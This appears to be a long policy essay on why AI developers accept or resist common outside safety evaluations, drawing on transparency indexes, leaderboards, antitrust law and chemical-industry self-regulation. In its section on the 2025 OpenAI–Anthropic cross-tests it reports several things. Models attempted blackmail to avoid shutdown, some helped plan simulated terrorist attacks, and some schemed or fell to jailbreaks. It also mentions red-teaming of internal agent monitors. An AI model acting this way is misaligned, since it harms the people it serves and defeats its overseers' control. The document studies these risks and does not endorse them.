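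The other scorecard, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), rated 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their models, from how they build them to how people use them. The average score was 40 out of 100, well below the previous year's, according to Stanford's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025). The researchers had made several indicators stricter, so the fall overstates how much companies cut back. Still, nothing suggests that three editions of the index led companies to disclose more. In 2023 the best companies scored between 47 and 54, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

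Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, wrote their own reports for the 2025 edition, and the researchers had to write the other six, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). Those six companies included xAI, which scored 14, and Anthropic, even though it had the best grade for sharing information in the Safety Index. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* concludes that a company's openness depends mostly on its own priorities, not on industry-wide incentives. If standing strongly motivated companies in general, their scores would probably be closer together.

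### What makes an outside test convincing

The Safety Index also gives some direct evidence on the second premise. Its panel scored OpenAI highest for risk assessment, partly because the company works with a wide range of external testers, so informed readers do give credit for outside tests.

Outside reviewers discount developers' safety evaluations heavily. OpenAI's grade was only a C+, and the panel found that almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. Some developers pay their testers, and others disclose little about whether testers are free to publish. OpenAI was the only company to explain how its outside testing related to its internal use of models. It acknowledged that the testing had finished only after broad internal use, and the institute criticised it for this, while rivals that disclosed nothing gave the panel less to criticise.

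A common evaluation could remove some of these doubts, since no developer would choose its own tester or decide what the tester may publish. It would convince people who read test reports, such as legislative staff, experts and journalists. Most voters would never hear of it, except perhaps when a company failed it.

### Do trusted developers get more say?

Anthropic is the natural test of the third premise because it leads the Safety Index and outside bodies have tested its models for years. Policymakers do listen to it. In October 2026, a draft federal bill by Anthropic leaked, and Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, said policymakers had wanted to see the company's ideas in legislative form. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement that Anthropic had shared the text with a small number of congressional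 offices.

The invitation had a downside for Anthropic, because a company that gains influence with legislators can lose the trust of people who had vouched for it. Zvi Mowshowitz, a widely read commentator on AI who worries about its risks, called the terms bad and took the draft as evidence that Anthropic would settle for too little.

Other evidence goes against the premise. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described Anthropic as isolated in July, although rival developers increasingly shared its main fear, that AI was advancing faster than anyone could safely control. A month earlier, the government had ordered restrictions on its Fable 5 model within days of release (Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*), and it lifted them only at the end of June (Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*). OpenAI later faced similar restrictions, so officials seem to have been reacting to what the models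 could do rather than who had built them, but Anthropic's record still did not spare it from the restrictions.

The White House accord is the clearest counterexample. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company had received a D+ two months earlier, drafted it after talking to the Speaker of the House. His ally Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which the index does not grade.

Access to policymakers therefore depends more on size and political connections than on test results. A good record may still help a developer persuade sceptical staff once it has access, but this benefit is smaller than claimed. If standing raises Alder's chance of getting its preferred protocol by five percentage points instead of fifteen, it is worth $1 million, and Alder again refuses to publish.

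### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, quietly weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying for rules that serve its own interests. They conclude that the company is "not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*.

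Constantin (2026) points out in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the signatories rarely agree about AI. They range from the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Judea Pearl to Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. The signatories include many of the people a legislator might call for advice, so they are an important audience for a company seeking standing, although they are not a sample of public opinion and some run AI companies themselves.

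The chair and the president of the Future of Life Institute both signed, as did David Krueger, one of the seven experts who graded the companies for the institute's index. That index had ranked Anthropic first, but with only a C+, so the signers could call the company unsafe without contradicting it. Outscoring its rivals did not protect Anthropic from that criticism.

The statement singles out Anthropic because its signatories believe only Anthropic presents itself as a safety company and uses that reputation for commercial and political ends. xAI failed the index but faced no such campaign. A developer that seeks moral legitimacy invites people to hold it to a higher standard, a drawback that the simple argument for standing leaves out.

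In September, after a departing researcher accused Anthropic of gambling with people's lives, the company replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and pointed to its own testing, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. That claim compares Anthropic with its rivals, and no company can prove such a claim by testing only its own models. A common evaluation could have helped Anthropic respond to part of the criticism.

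Evaluation scores would not settle the other charges against Anthropic. An audit would have to determine whether it weakened its pledges. Its lobbying is on the public record, which is mixed, since it also backed the Illinois law that made annual audits compulsory. Nate Soares, who signed the statement, goes further in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He argues that a company that takes it upon itself to build superintelligence must do everything it can to change the circumstances that seem to make this necessary. Passing every test would not show that Anthropic had done so.

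The share sale still raised more than $81 billion, although a statement published one day earlier had little time to affect it.

### Safetywashing

Critics of safety testing have a more technical reason to distrust good results. In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues used the word "safetywashing" for presenting general progress in AI as progress in safety. They scored many models' general capability on standard benchmarks and checked how closely those scores correlated with the models' results on safety benchmarks. For many safety benchmarks the correlation was high, so a developer could improve its "safety" score just by building a more capable model.

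Suppose three models score 60, 75 and 90 for general capability, and 58, 74 and 91 on a test of honesty. Both tests rank the models in the same order, so the developer of the best model can't use its honesty score to claim it worked harder on honesty. But if another model scores 75 for capability and 82 for honesty, the eight points above the 74 that its capability predicts may reflect real safety work.

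The problem has persisted since the paper was published. The 2026 Safety Index still draws on four sets of safety benchmarks, but its reviewers treated good scores as little more than "basic functionality" and noted that strong scores coexist with serious harm to users. The index's report also uses the term more broadly, for companies that market their products as safer than others when the differences hardly matter for the largest risks. In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of a research group critical of the industry, makes a similar complaint about the "veneer of safety" that Anthropic had used to market itself.

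Defenders of testing can reasonably reply that when greater capability makes a model give fewer wrong medical answers, the model is still safer for patients, even if its developer deserves no special credit. They can also reply that general progress usually makes results look worse on tests of dangerous capabilities. In the test with forty simulated networks, for example, a more capable model tends to steal more files.

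A shared protocol also stops each developer from picking benchmarks that make it look good. But if the developers choose such benchmarks together, they will all look safer and have an official-looking result to cite. Results under the protocol should therefore show the model's general capability beside each safety score.

### Raising rivals' costs

Large developers may also support demanding tests because smaller companies can't afford them, a strategy economists call raising rivals' costs. If a common evaluation costs $6 million, Alder would spend 0.03 per cent of its $20 billion revenue on it, while a start-up with $60 million in revenue would spend 10 per cent. Alder could benefit from this burden on its rivals even if it gained nothing from its own result.

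In Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, accuses Anthropic of using fear of AI to obtain strict rules that only it could easily follow, at the expense of start-ups and open-source models.

OpenAI faced the same suspicion in August 2026 when it asked California to strengthen SB 53. Darren Kimura, who heads a company that sells systems for controlling AI, said the extra staff and monitoring would burden independent developers and could form a "moat" around established ones (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI very likely knew of this effect, because a year earlier it had told Governor Newsom that large firms could absorb the cost of complying with state rules but that "early-stage teams often cannot".

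SB 53 partly addresses this concern because its requirement to publish a safety framework applies only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. For a company at that threshold, a $6 million evaluation costs 1.2 per cent of annual revenue, and the start-up pays nothing. Voluntary evaluations have no such threshold, so if government buyers came to expect a published result from every supplier, the start-up would have to pay for an evaluation or lose the business.

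Kimura also thought that the protections might be needed as models grew more capable, and saw no conflict between the two explanations. He is right that a self-interested proposal can be good policy, but the accusation still reduces the standing that the proposal was meant to earn. A developer such as Alder could counter it by offering to help pay for small companies' tests, or by supporting exemptions for models that pose little danger, since a company that mainly wanted to burden its rivals would have no reason to do either.

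### Passing a test or agreeing to one

Developers currently get much of their credit for agreeing to cooperate. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* page cites testing of its models by organisations including CAISI, UK AISI and the evaluator METR as evidence that it keeps its promises on testing. In the Safety Index, five of the ten indicators for information sharing concern voluntary cooperation, such as signing the European code or answering the institute's own survey. Companies without their own safety framework still got a slightly better grade for having signed safety commitments, although one reviewer dismissed those commitments as generic.

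Officials can infer that a developer is careful from its agreement to be tested, but only if a careless developer would refuse. Suppose that agreeing to a test gives a developer standing in policy debates worth $3 million, and that failing it publicly later costs $5 million. Alder, a careful developer, has an 80 per cent chance of passing, and Cedar, a careless one, has a 20 per cent chance. On average, Alder would gain $2 million by agreeing and Cedar would lose $1 million, so only Alder has a financial reason to agree.

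| | Alder's expected gain | Cedar's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| The tester publishes every result | $3m − 0.2 × $5m = $2m | $3m − 0.8 × $5m = −$1m |
| Results stay confidential | $3m | $3m |

If the tester publishes every result, only Alder signs, so officials can learn something from its signature before anyone runs the test. They learn nothing from the signatures if the results stay confidential, because both companies sign.

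Officials could reward only the companies that pass a common evaluation, but developers would then press for an easy test. A poor result on dangerous capabilities also doesn't prove that a developer was careless, since it may only mean that the model is very capable. Officials would do better to give companies credit for agreeing in advance to publish whatever the test finds, and then judge each company by how it deals with the result.

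President Trump praised the companies' self-policing on the day they signed the accord, more than two months before they agreed on a date for hiring auditors. The companies have therefore already received credit for letting auditors in, regardless of what the auditors find.

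## Trade secrets and the fear of exposure

A developer that lets auditors in can still limit what they see and publish. One reason to do so is the proprietary cost of disclosure, which counts against all five gains in the participation condition. A common evaluation can expose more than trade secrets, although people often treat the cost of disclosure as a matter of trade secrets. A rule that protects a company from one kind of exposure may not protect it from another.

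### Five fears

Alder's most valuable secret is Heron's weights. Anyone who copied them could run the model without paying Alder and without its safeguards. Testers would need white-box access to see them. The Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed draft EU rules that would give the European Commission's evaluators access to a model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts it, along with every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It argued that tests through the ordinary interface can't find some of the most serious risks.

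Alder's methods can leak even if the weights don't. Heron's written reasoning contains hints about how Alder trained it, and a rival that collects enough of Heron's answers can train its own model to imitate them. Secrets could also leak through the tester. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems for weaknesses. It believes they reached nothing sensitive.

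A test before launch also reveals release plans. Testers learn that Heron exists, roughly how capable it is and perhaps when it will go on sale. A rival with that information could bring forward its own launch. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes giving each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Only the researchers working on an evaluation can see the model's answers, and they use a separate, secret copy of the testing code.

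A third fear is ranking below a rival. A comparison can show Heron's score alongside those of other models without revealing how Heron works. The loss comes from buyers learning something true about Heron's quality, which is the purpose of the test.

Alder may also worry about giving attackers a list of weaknesses. A useful report on Heron's safeguards would describe the attacks that got past them, and criminals could try the same attacks before Alder fixed the flaws. Other companies could be harmed too, because one attack may work on several models. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) points out that researchers who find a flaw often tell only one developer, although many others have the same problem.

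Finally, Alder's lawyers may worry about antitrust law, which restricts what competitors can agree on and tell each other. Companies that write a protocol together have to discuss their tests, and might end up discussing unreleased models or launch dates.

Organisers can learn which fear matters most to a developer by removing one at a time. If the developer refuses a test for fear of exposing its model's weights, they can offer one that uses only the ordinary interface. If it still refuses, it has another reason.

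### When silence stops being bad news

The unravelling argument, in which every developer except the worst publishes its result, rests on the assumption that publishing costs almost nothing. The accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia dropped that assumption in a 1983 article, *Discretionary Disclosure*. In his model, a manager knows something about the value of a company and can reveal it to investors, but revealing it imposes a fixed proprietary cost. The manager therefore publishes only news good enough to make up for the cost, and a higher cost raises that threshold. Investors can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or fairly good news that isn't worth publishing, so they don't assume the worst.

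The earlier market of five models, where silent models sell for their average quality, shows the effect. A developer now publishes when

*quality of its model − price of a silent model > proprietary cost.*

| Models still silent | Price of each | Next that could publish | Gain before the cost | At a cost of 0.75 | At a cost of 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 | 3 | 5 | 2 | Publishes | Publishes |
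| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 2.5 | 4 | 1.5 | Publishes | Stays silent |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | Publishes | – |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 | Stays silent | – |

At a cost of 0.75, the three best developers publish, and buyers can still infer that the other two models are the weakest. At 1.6, only the best developer publishes, and the other four models sell for 2.5 each. The developer of the second-best model would gain 1.5 by publishing but pay 1.6, so it stays silent, and buyers can't tell its model from the three weaker ones. If the cost rose above 2, nobody would publish.

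The developer of the worst model gets 1.5 when the cost is 0.75 and 2.5 when the cost is 1.6, so it benefits if everyone believes that disclosure is dangerous. A legislator who hears that publishing test results would endanger trade secrets should remember that the companies with the weakest results have the most reason to say so.

Verrecchia's fixed cost doesn't fit AI perfectly, because the cost of disclosure can depend on the result. If Heron steals two files out of 40, the result would be of little use to an attacker, but a detailed account of how it stole 38 would be dangerous. For tests of dangerous capabilities, the proprietary cost is probably highest for the most capable models, so their developers may have a good reason to keep the details private.

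### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

OpenAI and Anthropic accepted some of these risks when they tested each other's models in June and July 2025. They published the results on 27 August.

The terms avoided the most serious leaks because neither company needed the other's weights or launch dates. Both tested only models that were already public: Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, and GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini from OpenAI. OpenAI (2025) reported that it used the public interface for software developers to access the Claude models. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests.

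OpenAI's tests covered four subjects:

- Conflicting instructions. In one test, users tried to trick a model into revealing a password that its operator had told it to protect. Both Claude models and o3 had perfect scores.
- Jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards. The Claude models did less well than o3 and o4-mini.
- Factual questions without access to the web. The Claude models refused to answer as many as 70 per cent of them. In a test about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers but also made more things up.
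- Scheming, such as lying about a task or cheating on it. OpenAI ran 13 simulated situations 100 times each. Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates, and there was almost no difference between the two companies.

Anthropic looked at other behaviour, including flattery, blackmail, sabotage and willingness to help with crimes. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report, says Claude-based agents generated thousands of simulated conversations. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than the Claude models or o3 to help with simulated misuse, including planning terrorist attacks. Every model would attempt blackmail to keep itself running when given a clear opportunity and a strong incentive. Anthropic also found o3 better aligned than its own Opus 4 on most measures.

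Each company therefore let a competitor publish unflattering findings about its products, and Anthropic published one about its own. This is good evidence that the fear of exposure doesn't always prevent publication. But OpenAI had launched GPT-5 earlier in August, and it mentioned in its report that GPT-5 improved on several of the problems. Bad results about older models harm a company less, especially when it can announce a fix at the same time.

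The results are not a basis for ranking the two companies, because each used its own tests. OpenAI had developed almost all of its scheming scenarios by looking for weaknesses in its own smaller reasoning models, so the tests may have missed weaknesses peculiar to Claude. Anthropic's tools were poorly suited to OpenAI's interface and may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage. Anthropic also relied heavily on Claude models to summarise and score the conversations. Anthropic left out OpenAI's o3-pro because it didn't work with Anthropic's tools, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*. OpenAI wrote that it was not aiming for "exact, apples-to-apples comparisons".

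A shared protocol would have removed some of these problems and forced the companies to settle others beforehand. For instance, they would have had to decide how many correct answers they would accept losing to avoid one false one. Claude's 70 per cent refusal rate could be a strength or a weakness depending on that choice.

### The dispute over Claude

Before the reports came out, the two companies disagreed over another use of Claude. On 1 August, Anthropic announced that it was withdrawing OpenAI's access to the Claude API (Crouse, 2025, *Claude API Controversy*). OpenAI's engineers had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, ahead of the launch of GPT-5. Anthropic's terms prohibit customers from using Claude to build a competing product or train a competing model.

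OpenAI replied that testing other companies' systems to measure progress and improve safety was standard in the industry. Anthropic said OpenAI could keep its access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported that Anthropic had revoked the special access granted for the exercise, but Anthropic's statement makes this less likely. Techzine also reported that both companies called the dispute unrelated to the exercise.

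The dispute still shows why a developer might not want a rival to test its model. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared Claude with its own models on coding and creative writing, as well as on requests involving self-harm and defamation. OpenAI could use the same connection for safety testing and competitive research, and Anthropic can't easily tell which one it is doing. Alder could let an independent body test Heron without giving competitors the same access.

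### Choosing which scores to publish

A developer that fears a low ranking can also take a test several times and publish only its best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) investigated this on Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard where visitors enter a request and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The study analysed about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025.

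Singh and colleagues found that companies could test several private versions of a model at once without publishing every score. By their count, Meta tested 27 private versions between January and March 2025, when it was about to release Llama 4, and Google tested ten. Meta's total was 43 when they included a separate leaderboard for images. The researchers found no private versions from academic laboratories.

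Luck inflates the highest of several scores, as it did when Alder shopped around among three testers. If 27 identical versions of Heron took part, and chance typically moved each score up or down by 10 points, the highest would be about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues tested the effect of chance on the real leaderboard by submitting two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

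Arena, which operates the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our response*. It said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could submit as many versions as its systems could handle. The two identical copies' scores were also within the normal margin of error. Arena estimated that choosing the best of 50 versions would add only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this advantage would disappear as new votes came in.

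Singh and colleagues had estimated a much larger effect from a simulation, but they put it at about 100 points from ten versions in one part of their paper and about 50 points from 20 in another. On the usual scale for such ratings, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64 per cent of its contests, and one with an 11-point lead wins about 52 per cent. Arena objected that the simulated figure depended on how much variation the researchers had assumed. Several of the researchers also work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

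Arena's reply on the size of the effect is persuasive about luck, since new votes correct a lucky score, but those votes don't remove the advantage a company gains by choosing the version that suits Arena's voters. Arena considers this selection a benefit, because a good test should help companies find their best model. But a buyer who wants a model for medical records may not share the tastes of Arena's visitors.

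The reply also doesn't address unpublished scores. Arena said it publishes a score only for the model a company releases, so a company cannot simply report its highest test score. The programmer Simon Willison objected that a company could still submit dozens of models, release the one with the highest score and quietly withdraw the rest. A buyer would not know whether the published score came from the first model the company tested or the twenty-seventh.

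Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every score permanently and limit how many private versions a company can test, for example to three at a time. Under the milder rule Arena promised, a company that tests more than ten versions in parallel before release will have its score marked "provisional" until the released model has received 2,000 new votes. Meta's 27 versions would have triggered that mark if they had all run at once, but Google's ten would not have.

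To prevent this kind of selection, a common evaluation would have to require developers to register each model before testing and to publish every result. These rules would increase the fear of ranking badly, since a developer could no longer withdraw a poor score. Without them, the published results would partly measure how many attempts each company could afford.

### What evaluators may see and publish

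According to Brundage and colleagues, the contracts that outside evaluators sign for confidential access let developers substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, supports rigorous and secure third-party assessments, but only "where appropriate", which leaves developers a lot of discretion.

When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025 under terms like these, OpenAI reviewed the report before publication. Lucas Sato of METR listed the cuts: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report. Sato said the cuts did not affect METR's conclusions or tone, though readers could not check this. He considered the review reasonable for a report that was not meant as formal oversight.

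The terms improved in 2026 with the pilot project behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Unlike under some earlier agreements, the participating companies had no right to approve the public report. They could still redact or anonymise their own confidential information, and METR did not point out every redaction. Until a company approved the use of its information, it could also leave without the public finding out.

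These two protections address different fears. Redaction is enough to protect a trade secret. The right to leave silently also protects a company that doesn't like its results. Buyers who don't know that Alder took part can't draw any conclusion from its absence.

Developers have nevertheless allowed METR to look for weaknesses in sensitive systems. In separate exercises in 2026, METR staff spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their internal AI agents. METR announced that both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities. This suggests that a company can give a tester it trusts deep access and even accept public criticism from it. It doesn't show that the companies would accept a ranking, because the published summaries did not put the two companies' results on a common scale.

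Evaluators have also begun to agree on what to ask for. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent testing organisations, has proposed minimum conditions for their independence, access and openness. If every evaluator insisted on the same conditions, Alder could not avoid them by choosing a more compliant tester. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on how independent and qualified evaluators should be under the European code. A recognised qualification could make Alder less worried about leaks, since someone would have checked the tester's security.

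Some information should be public whatever the contract says. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends that evaluators explain why they developed a test, which risks it covers and in what contexts its results apply. None of this requires Alder to reveal how it built Heron, so a contract that keeps even these facts secret protects the company from comparison more than it protects its technology.

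### The antitrust problem

American antitrust law adds a legal risk to cooperation between competitors. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that courts treat price fixing and dividing up a market as illegal in themselves. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

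Developers that agree on how to test their models would probably face the second, milder approach. The risk is greater at the fourth degree of acceptance. Suppose Alder and its four rivals agree not to release any model that steals more than 20 files. The agreement might prevent serious crimes, but it would also keep products off the market. Felstead discusses a similar plan, in which developers would jointly pause work after finding a dangerous capability, and warns that a court could see it as an illegal restriction on output. A company that sets its own limit avoids much of this risk, because breaking the law requires an agreement with another company.

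Uncertainty about antitrust law can deter companies even from cooperation that a court would allow. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had described some forms of it as generally safe. Anthropic has said clearer antitrust rules would help determine whether and how developers can work together on safety standards. Felstead suggests fear of regulators may be one reason the 2025 exercise covered only public models, although both companies also had obvious commercial reasons to keep unreleased models from a rival.

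The fear has not prevented all cooperation. By August 2026 the frontier developers had signed a joint letter about "pacing" AI development, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), and three of them were soon planning a standards body. A public letter carries less legal risk than an agreement to delay a product, but companies afraid of any contact with competitors would have avoided both the letter and the standards body.

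Felstead proposes several ways to reduce the uncertainty. The two agencies could issue new guidelines that explicitly protect safety research. Developers could also ask the Justice Department for its view of a planned evaluation before starting it. Congress could extend a law that already protects some joint research. Under that law, courts apply the rule of reason, and a company that loses may have to pay only the actual damages instead of triple that amount. The law excludes agreements that restrict output, so Congress would have to amend it to cover a joint pause.

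An independent tester would solve much of the problem without any change in the law. Alder would deal only with the tester, and its rivals would learn Heron's score when everyone else did. Antitrust law is therefore a weak objection to companies taking the same test, though it is a serious objection to their jointly deciding what to release.

### What the remedies cost

Each of the main remedies deals with some fears and leaves others. Most also make the results harder to compare or check:

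| Remedy | Fear it addresses | What it costs in comparability |
|---|---|---|
| Secure testing site | Leaks of weights or methods | Outsiders can't repeat the test |
| Held-back questions | Attackers copying tasks or attacks; rivals training on the test | Outsiders can't check whether the questions are fair |
| Delayed publication | Revealing release plans; attacks on flaws not yet repaired | Results may describe models no longer on sale |
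| Pass mark instead of a score | Ranking just below a rival | Differences between models on the same side of the mark disappear |
| Antitrust guidance | Breaking the law by cooperating | None |

At a secure site, testers could examine Heron's weights on computers with no outside connection and leave with only their findings. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to a few auditors on the company's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. They note that companies already share secrets under controlled terms with financial auditors and potential buyers. The results remain comparable if every model runs with the same tools and time limits, but less so if each company provides its own site, because a model might fail at Alder's site and succeed at Cedar's only because Cedar's computers are faster.

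Held-back questions may not stay secret, because a developer that runs its own model for the testers can record them. On Chatbot Arena, companies that run their own models can collect every request visitors send to those models. Singh and colleagues found that training a model on such data raised its win rate from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent on a related automated test. Arena replied that this test did not represent its leaderboard. Even so, a developer that had seen the questions in a fixed test would have a clear advantage the next time. The organisers would need to write new questions of equal difficulty for each round, or run the test somewhere the developer couldn't record them.

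Keeping questions secret could also make existing tests more useful. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that companies give their internal tests to third parties, who would keep them private and run them on many companies' models. If a third party had done this with the tests from the 2025 exercise, it could have tested every model under the same conditions and scored them all the same way. The questions might still have favoured one company, so the third party would need to mix tests from several developers.

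If the organisers delay publication, Alder should use the time to tell other developers about attacks that might work on their models, as Stanford CRFM's proposal for coordinated reporting would encourage. But if the delay is six months and Alder replaces Heron every four months, buyers will read about a model they can no longer choose. A short delay, with the same publication date for everyone, would keep the results more useful to buyers. For example, the organisers could publish the scores after 60 days and withhold the details of an attack until the affected companies had fixed the flaw.

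Reporting only whether a model passed or failed leaves out the most information. If the limit is 20 stolen files, Heron with 12 and a rival with 19 both pass, although the rival is much closer to the limit. A model that steals 21 fails, although its result is almost the same as the rival's. Alder no longer has to fear ranking just below a competitor, but it may worry more about failing.

Even so, buyers can learn more from a published pass mark than from exact scores that developers keep secret. In the market of five models, only the best developer published when the proprietary cost was 1.6. Suppose testers offer only a pass mark for a quality of at least 3, and publishing it costs 0.75 because it reveals less to rivals. Models that pass are worth 4 on average and the other two are worth 1.5, so each of the three best developers gains 2.5 by publishing, which is more than the 0.75 it costs.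 Buyers can no longer identify the best model, but they can avoid the two worst, which would be more useful to a hospital that mainly wants to avoid a dangerous product.

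## Whether rivals join, and who chooses the test

A published pass mark helps buyers avoid the worst models only if enough developers take the test. Each developer's decision depends partly on what it expects its rivals to do, and developers that agree to be tested may still choose an easy test.

### Leaving the test to rivals

In the earlier example of acting ahead of a law, five developers decided together. The law would have cost each of them 100, and full participation in a common evaluation lowered its probability by 0.2. Each developer therefore paid 15 to take part and saved an expected 20.

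Suppose instead that they decide separately, and that each acceptance lowers the probability by 0.04. Alder's own acceptance saves it 4 and costs it 15. If the other four accept, Alder gains 5 by joining and 16 by free-riding, which means enjoying a benefit that others pay for. The others face the same choice, so nobody joins.

The result changes if legislators will hold back only when all five accept. If the other four join, Alder would lose the whole 20 by refusing, so paying 15 is worthwhile. But Alder has to trust its rivals, because if any one of them refuses, the rest will have paid for nothing.

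A minimum-participation rule removes that risk. Each developer signs on the condition that the evaluation starts only when a stated number have signed, and nobody pays until then. If each participant again lowers the probability by 0.04, the number matters a good deal:

| Participants required | Net result for each participant | Gain for each developer outside |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 − 15 = −3 | 12 |
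| 4 | 16 − 15 = +1 | 16 |
| 5 | 20 − 15 = +5 | Nobody is outside |

If the rule requires three developers to sign, nobody signs. If it requires four, the agreement can last, since the evaluation ends if any of them leaves. But each developer would rather be the fifth, who benefits without signing, and may wait for the others to commit. Requiring all five prevents free-riding but gives every company a veto. If the European code had needed every large developer's signature, Meta could have stopped it alone.

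Developers of different sizes may not need such a rule. If the law would cost the largest developer 400, accepting the evaluations itself saves it 16, so it joins whatever the others do. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, describe a similar result from a theoretical study by Dawson and Segerson, in which a critical number of firms keep a voluntary scheme credible even though others free-ride, because those firms would lose the most from stricter regulation.

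Free-riding also affects only the gains that developers share, such as a milder law. Extra sales go to the company that takes the test. If a published result brought Alder sales worth 12, its total gain from joining alone would be 16, enough to cover the cost.

### Chemical companies without sanctions

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public blamed the whole chemical industry. The American industry's main trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. It consisted of ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes required a company to keep reducing its waste, for instance, but let it decide by how much. Companies assessed their own progress each year, and in the programme's first decade the association expelled nobody for falling short.

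King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members improved faster than other chemical companies. They studied 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using the same public database of toxic releases as the research on the 33/50 programme. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared a facility's emissions with what its size and line of business would predict.

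Large companies and well-known ones were more likely to be members, which makes sense because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. To measure how well known a company was, King and Lenox asked business students whether they recognised its name or brands. Companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business were also more likely to join. They may have wanted help, or to protect themselves by looking like everyone else.

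Members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did. The difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between firms, so it is safer to conclude only that membership did not speed up improvement. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, and after 1990 non-members improved faster than before while members did not. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn outside attention to the companies that stayed out.

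Gamper-Rabindran and Finger thought these results hard to interpret, partly because the adjusted estimate relied on the few plants that joined or left. They looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant being studied. For example, local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might give Dow a reason to join Responsible Care, but would not directly change emissions at a Dow plant in Louisiana.

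*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) used this approach on 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. Participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme, at a time when pollution at the average plant was falling by 4 per cent a year. An earlier version of the study found no average reduction and, in some calculations, an increase of 7 to 9 per cent in air pollution relative to plant size. The size of the harm is therefore uncertain, but neither version found that members polluted less on average.

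The programme did appear to reduce accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that participation prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a 69.3 per cent reduction. A second method, which matched similar plants, gave a smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Companies may have taken accident prevention more seriously because an explosion damages their own plant and makes the news, while slightly higher routine emissions rarely do either.

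From 2005, the programme required every participant to be certified by an independent third party. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* compared 1,460 facilities inside and outside the programme between 1995 and 2010 and found that this requirement had no significant effect on accidents. The study did not cover pollution, where members had done worst. The finding is still a warning for the White House accord, under which companies set their own internal standards before an auditor assesses their controls. Certification may change little if a company has already chosen a standard it can meet.

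### Nuclear operators with a regulator behind them

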